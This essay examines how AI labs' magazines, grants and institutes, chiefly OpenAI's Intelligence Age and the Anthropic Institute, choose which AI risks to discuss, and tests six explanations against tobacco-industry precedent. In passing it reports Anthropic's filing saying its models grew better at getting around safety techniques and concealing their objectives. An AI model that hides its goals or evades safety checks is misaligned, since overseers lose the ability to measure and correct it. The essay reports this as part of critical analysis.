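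OpenAI invites people to challenge its proposals, so the grants don't require agreement. But applicants are most likely to fit the programme if they accept the company's premise that superintelligence is coming and society should prepare to share the benefits. Someone who thinks governments should stop companies from building it is much less likely to fit. The credits, which could be worth ten times the cash, may also favour some methods, because they are far more useful to a team testing an AI system than to a historian of labour law. The grants could therefore produce industrial selection even if the judges were fair.

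### The Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute is closer to a research department than to a magazine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Head of Public Benefit, leads it. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts its staff at about 30, drawn from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests what the company's most advanced models can do, including things that could be dangerous. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team studies its effects on work.

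Anthropic says the Institute will use information that only AI developers have and will be "reporting candidly" about what it learns. The announcement mentions neither an endowment nor a right to publish without the company's approval. While Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies, Clark told The Verge that he had "no concerns" about research funding. He may be right, but an endowment would protect the Institute more than his assurance does.

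Anthropic presents this closeness as an advantage. It drew up the research agenda with staff across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic working for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic also expects the Institute's findings to influence its own decisions (Anthropic, 2026). Insiders may find it easier to influence engineers, as the example of Google's model cards suggested, but researchers who help make a company's decisions are poorly placed to judge them afterwards.

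Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT, was among the Institute's first recruits. She now works to connect Anthropic's economic research to the training of its models. A rival's critic can be a valuable employee, and a company can hire one without accepting any criticism of itself. It is still unknown how Anthropic would treat similar criticism of its own products.

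Some questions on the agenda are awkward for a company that sells AI. How will people become experts if AI takes over the junior jobs where they used to learn? Will people think less critically as they defer to AI? Could AI companies and governments slow the spread of AI through particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation? If AI systems began to improve themselves very rapidly, who should have the power to slow them down? The Institute also pays outside fellows to work on such questions for four months, mentored by its staff.

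Some of the results reflect badly on the product. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the economics team models the American economy in 2030. If growth is no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than ever before, wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers, who include many of Anthropic's customers. The team presents this mainly as a problem of sharing the gains, because society would be far richer overall. A reader who accepts that framing will probably think about taxes and benefits before asking whether companies should automate the jobs at all.

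The Institute also favours more information about AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes Anthropic's own figures and a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal systems. That access would be a much stronger safeguard than a promise of candour if the evaluators could publish what they found. The article also supports a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Clark has made a similar case on the radio. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports his view that slowing down depends on companies acting together.

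In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic admits that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions". In a pilot project, three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic collected the data and the groups analysed it independently. This gives researchers more freedom than Meta's project on teenagers. But only three groups took part, and they still relied on the company to collect the data.

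### Which risks the venues have covered so far

A small count gives a rough idea of the topics these venues choose. It covers all four posts on Intelligence Age and ten pieces from the Anthropic Institute. Three of the ten appeared in the Institute's section of the company's website: the economic scenarios, the measurements, and an article on AI that improves itself. Another four come from Anthropic's *Economics* page and three from its *Societal Impacts* page. The last column sorts the 35 questions in the Institute's research agenda. Each item counts once, under its main risk.

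| Main risk | Intelligence Age posts | Anthropic Institute pieces | Anthropic Institute questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Jobs | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Concentration of power or wealth | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Children and mental health | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy and local costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company's own conduct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another risk, several, or none | 1 | 5 | 13 |
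| Total | 4 | 10 | 35 |

Many items had no obvious category. "The Silent Consensus" counts as loss of control but could reasonably go under concentration of power. Questions about surveillance count as misuse, although governments might use surveillance to concentrate power. Four questions about AI's effects on how people think and behave overlap with mental health but aren't mainly about it. Some of the Institute's pieces were categorised using only their titles and short descriptions. The Institute's team pages also include work that may predate it.

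The second column leaves out the Frontier Red Team, which is the largest gap. Anthropic's *Research* lists 39 posts from that team, 30 from Societal Impacts and 28 from Economics, over a period that began before the Institute opened. The team works on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so including it would probably make misuse the most common risk. TBPN is also missing, because a fair count would mean sorting roughly 500 hours of live television since April. OpenAI was still choosing grant recipients in June, so its grants had produced nothing to count by then.

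Jobs, electricity bills and children's safety were all issues in the midterm campaign. Jobs feature prominently in both Intelligence Age's posts and Anthropic's agenda, but no post or agenda question is mainly about electricity bills or children's safety. These zero counts are more reliable than the small differences between the other rows, at least for the agenda, which is a complete list.

The companies discuss the missing subjects elsewhere. On the day it launched the Institute, Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team, whose subjects include protecting electricity customers from higher bills. OpenAI's policy newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025), covered how the company responds to users in distress, along with its proposals for uniform American regulation and a "Right to AI". This may be because companies leave long-term questions to their researchers and essayists, and give subjects that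 could soon lead to rules or lawsuits to staff who speak for the company. If so, someone who reads only the research and essays will see the company discuss the distant future openly but miss its position on the harms people want lawmakers to deal with now.

None of the counted posts or pieces mainly criticises the company that owns the outlet. The most critical passages, such as Ball's attack on the industry's fatalism and Anthropic's admission about whose questions get answered, apply to AI companies in general. Anthropic has published reports on its own models' misconduct, including *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, but they appear on its *Alignment* page, which belongs to a team outside the Institute. OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote about the dangers of the company's technology, but not in Intelligence Age. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026)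 describes how hard it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned with human intentions, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

Anthropic also assesses its own conduct in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. The report covers five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary, so Anthropic is not the only judge, but the Trust is part of the company's governance.

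### Venues with other backers

Independent organisations choose their subjects too. The AI Now Institute, a group outside the labs, lists twelve areas of work in *Research*. Several, such as climate, infrastructure, biometrics and healthcare, have no counterpart among the Anthropic Institute's four, while others, including labour and safety, overlap. In July 2026, AI Now published a report on how AI agents meant to defend computers can make them less secure. But like the Anthropic Institute, AI Now has no separate area for children or copyright, so company money isn't necessarily why a research agenda leaves them out.

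Foundations also pay for magazines that discuss AI's dangers. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, publishes *Noema*, which covers philosophy, politics and technology. Its essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for telling the public that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Another *Noema* essay, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra), disputes that AI systems are rebelling but accepts that they pose risks. Both essays question how AI companies describe the danger, while none of the four posts on Intelligence Age questions how OpenAI describes it. Two essays are too few to show what *Noema* usually prints.

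Some of the largest funders of work on AI risk have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has supported the magazine *Asterisk* and a fellowship that places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 that critics thought these fellows were drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing.

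This criticism resembles academics' criticism of company funding and has the same weakness, because donors who worry about extinction may be supporting people who already agree with them. Foundations can correct for the companies' choice of subjects only if they fund different ones. For example, a second fund for extinction research would add very little to what the public knows about who pays for a data centre's electricity.

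## What the record predicts about AI company talk of ethics and safety

People who distrust the AI companies' magazines and institutes often argue from what other industries did. The argument has three premises:

1. A company gains if the public holds some beliefs about risk and loses if it holds others.
2. The venues a company pays for tend to favour the beliefs it gains from.
3. AI labs are such companies, and they pay for such venues.

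If all three are true, the labs' venues will probably under-report the risks that would cost the labs most.

The second premise is generally true but has exceptions, such as Oettinger's work for IBM's programme at Harvard. The argument can therefore predict the overall balance across many essays, but not the content of any one essay.

The first premise is harder to apply to AI than to cigarettes, because it is unclear what a lab gains or loses from talk of existential risk (here mainly the risk of human extinction). *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several benefits for companies, such as making their products look powerful and encouraging investment. But the same talk could persuade a government to stop the companies' work. A critic who decides which risks are harmful for a lab to discuss only after seeing what it publishes can make any choice of topics fit the premise.

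Testing the prediction requires naming the costly risks in advance. Electricity bills, copyright, harm to children and a company's own misconduct are good candidates, because each could soon lead to a payment, a lawsuit or a restriction on products already on sale. None of the essays, articles or agenda questions tallied from the labs' venues was mainly about any of these. That fits the argument, but the tally was small and was made before this list, so it can only suggest a pattern for others to test.

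"Under-report" also needs a standard of comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The experts had no strong consensus for a magazine to depart from, and the labs discuss the top two choices at length.

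### Companies that call their own product dangerous

The main objection to the analogy is that tobacco companies denied the danger of their product, while some AI labs announce it. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that the list of risks was 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's list when Meta went public.

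Companies must disclose risks when they sell shares, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits. Staff who speak up about risks have neither of these reasons. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

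The analogy can still hold despite this objection, because sponsors have often protected themselves by drawing attention to one danger and away from another. But companies have usually distracted the public by pointing to a different cause of the same harm, whereas extinction and job losses are two possible effects of the same cause, AI. If AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, that doesn't suggest jobs are safe, and may suggest they aren't. Warnings about extinction could still take attention, time or money away from other subjects.

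Critics and defenders of AI companies have offered at least six explanations for the way the companies talk about risk. More than one may be true, and the combination may differ between companies.

### Denial

The history of tobacco most plainly suggests that AI labs will deny or minimise the danger, but this describes the investors who host *All-In* better than it describes the labs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in its filing and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem, "downplaying the danger quite a lot". A company could minimise the danger in this subtler way, by admitting to a possible catastrophe in its essays and then softening the point for investors.

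Mowshowitz may be right about the tone, but Anthropic also made damaging admissions in the filing that a company in denial would not have made. Nolan reports that the company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

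### Displacement of present harms

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru has called it a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, calls environmental damage the greater threat. This position can suit a company too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

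*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' reasoning. Critics claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. They infer that these effects distract from present harms.

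Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. They add that many of the people who signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction were academics and others with no stake in an AI company, and that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. These are good objections to the claim that talk of extinction attracted investment, but they don't rule it out. Uuk, one of the colleagues, also has an interest in the answer, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction.

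Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on readers directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in Study 2. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

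Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
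| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. They did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants in every group considered more likely than an existential catastrophe. In Study 1, the headlines also increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, though the increase was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3. An increase would make sense if people see both kinds of harm as effects of the same powerful technology.

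The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so it is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. Hoes and Gilardi then ran Study 3 with 4,800 people and found a small, statistically insignificant rise instead. Study 3 differed from Study 2 in that all its participants were American and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it was larger, and a real effect of 0.42 points should probably have shown up again.

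Hoes had no obvious wish to defend warnings about extinction. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

Participants could give a ten to both extinction and misinformation, but an institution often has to choose between long-term and present risks. If a legislative committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, six remain for everything else. A university that hires an alignment researcher can't use the same salary to hire someone who studies chatbots and children. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise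 and regulators' attention as an open question.

Institutions have devoted a lot of attention to existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the British government's 2023 summit, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and a safety bill that California's legislature passed. Calling these a distraction requires knowing what the same people would have done otherwise. A donor who fears extinction might have given nothing to research on bias, and a prime minister with no interest in superintelligence might not have held an AI summit at all.

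The EU's AI Act is one clearer example. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) reports that early drafts treated software that claims to read people's emotions mainly as a tool for mass manipulation, a danger the paper considers imagined. It says campaigners then got legislators to address the harm the software was actually doing. A bill can therefore focus on a remote danger at first and still be changed to address actual harm.

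Warnings about extinction might also suit companies even if they distract no one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that extinction is too hard to imagine and too unpleasant to think about to keep people politically active. If so, a company that wanted to avoid a public campaign against it would do better to talk about extinction than about teenagers' use of chatbots.

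A company leader can also mention a present harm and then treat opposition as a sign of something else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI companies should cover any increases in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has promised to. But he calls public hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He may be right about some voters, but others may simply not want a data centre near their home, and his conclusion suits a company that needs many more of them.

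### Warnings as advertisement

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He has criticized scholars as well as companies for this. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a 2024 essay in which he complains that progressive academics study the latest hyped technologies instead of those that are hurting people now.

Richard Seymour applies the idea to the labs in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a technology capable of wiping out humanity also sounds like one worth a huge share of society's money. Serazio (2026) makes the same point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, joking that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely answer your email. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe their warnings. Serazio doesn't accuse those giving the warnings of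 lying either, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

Because the claim is about the warnings' effects, evidence that they are sincere can't refute it. It depends on whether they attract customers or investors, and Serazio's own research fits poorly with it. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to reach customers, they apparently prefer to promote help with everyday tasks.

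If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company in the document it wrote to sell shares, which makes it less likely that the warnings are meant for investors. But Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks. This advertises the company's responsibility more than its product's power.

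In an earlier essay, Amodei explained that he had avoided discussing AI's benefits partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises him for using this explanation to exempt himself from the charge of hype before describing a marvellous future at length. His explanation may be honest, but it also shows that he expected people to trust a company less if it talked mainly about benefits.

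### Rules that burden rivals

A company might ask for regulation because complying would be harder for its competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help to write it, turning "public fears into private moats". Suppose every new model needs a safety test that costs $20 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on the test, while one with $500 million would spend 4%.

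Amodei's proposal does not fit the simplest version of this theory. He would require outside testing only for models that use more than a set amount of computing power, which would exempt most small companies but could still hold back large ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He argues that the leading company should not set the pace even if its fears are genuine. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the idea, which would be strange if they thought it would lock in Anthropic's lead.

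Companies have also asked for weaker rules. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which OpenAI encouraged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk AI narrowly. A narrow interpretation would have lightened the burden on OpenAI rather than created a barrier for others. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones.

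### Risks that engineers can test for

The labs may prefer to focus on dangers that their own engineers can measure and reduce. Company papers on safety concentrate on alignment and on testing before release, and Amodei's proposed law has a similar focus. It would let a government block a model because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He insists that this power should go no further. The government could not block a model over disinformation or concentration of power, although these worried the surveyed experts almost as much as cyberattacks did.

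Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, fears that a safety agenda led by governments and corporations could give a "veneer of safety" to AI that does other kinds of damage. For example, a model could pass every test for weapons risks and still help an employer exploit workers.

The natural defence of favouring testable risks is that a regulator needs a test a company can pass or fail, and nobody has one for concentration of power. Amodei also discusses job losses and abuses of state power at length in the same essay, and proposes other remedies for them, including wage insurance and possibly a basic income. The labs' venues cover both subjects too. So the preference for testable risks seems to be a better explanation of which rules Amodei wants governments to enforce than of what the labs talk about.

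Electricity bills don't fit this theory well, because they are very easy to measure but the labs' essays rarely discuss them. Unlike with cyberattacks, the solution is mainly to pay someone. Chatbot addiction might also be measurable. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that people overlook both addiction and the loss of skills, and compares corporate priorities' influence on policy to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry they are supposed to control. The Anthropic Institute's agenda includes questions about the loss of skills but none mainly about addiction.

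### Candour

The last explanation is that people who work at the labs know a lot about AI, are frightened by it, and say so. Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, before he had Anthropic to promote. Even some critics accept the evidence that this fear is sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) considers the prediction of extinction by 2030 absurd and thinks constant talk of it has made things worse. But he valued Coxon's posts because they revealed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

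A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its commitment than its statements, which are easy to make. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is stronger evidence if it was long and if technical problems would not have forced it anyway.

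The Anthropic Institute has also supported a remedy that could be expensive for its owner. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who lead the institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Someone reasoning from the analogy would not have expected this from a company's own institute. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until others accept it, though a sincere company might make the same promise if it thought stopping alone would let a less careful rival take the lead.

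Honest people can still produce a one-sided discussion through industrial selection, since someone who worries about extinction is probably more likely to take a job at Anthropic. Candour also doesn't explain the gaps in what the labs publish. If they reported whatever they knew about how people use chatbots, we would expect to see much more about users in distress.

### Comparing the explanations

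| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Mild tone of Anthropic's filing | Admissions in the same filing; Hubinger's reply to Coxon | Badly weakened for Anthropic |
| Displacement | No counted item mainly about electricity bills or children | Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Weakened for readers, open for institutions |
| Advertisement | Anthropic's pitch to investors as a responsible company | Cheerful television advertisements; danger played down in the filing | Weakened as a way to sell power, open as a way to sell trust |
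| Burdening rivals | A slowdown would help the leader | Exemption for smaller models; OpenAI's request for narrower rules | Weakened for small rivals, open for large ones |
| Testable risks | Company papers; the four risks in Amodei's proposal | Essays on jobs and power; silence on bills | Open for rules, weaker for topics |
| Candour | Coxon and Hubinger; the dispute with the government | Little about some present harms the labs can observe | Open, but incomplete |

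A cheap, reliable test for chatbot addiction would help show whether AI labs focus on certain risks because they can be tested or because they want to avoid costlier ones. If the labs then published their results and asked governments to require the test, the lack of a test had probably held them back. If they still said little about addiction, cost would be the better explanation.

Researchers could look for displacement in institutions by counting legislative hearings and research grants before and after a major warning about extinction. Evidence of displacement would be that hearings or grants on other AI risks fell, or grew more slowly than in places where the warning received less attention. A rise in extinction's share would not be enough on its own.

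To test whether warnings about catastrophe work as advertising, someone could show professional investors the same company's prospectus with and without the warnings and ask what they would pay for the shares. The dates of the warnings are weaker evidence, because companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a share sale or an investment round.

Lobbying records would be the best evidence of whether a lab talks about safety to hold back its competitors. If a lab asks officials for the same rules it supports in its essays, and keeps supporting them after an amendment makes it liable for harm from its own products, it probably isn't just trying to hold back competitors. The strongest evidence of candour would be if a lab found a serious danger, stopped work on its own, and published the reason while its rivals carried on.
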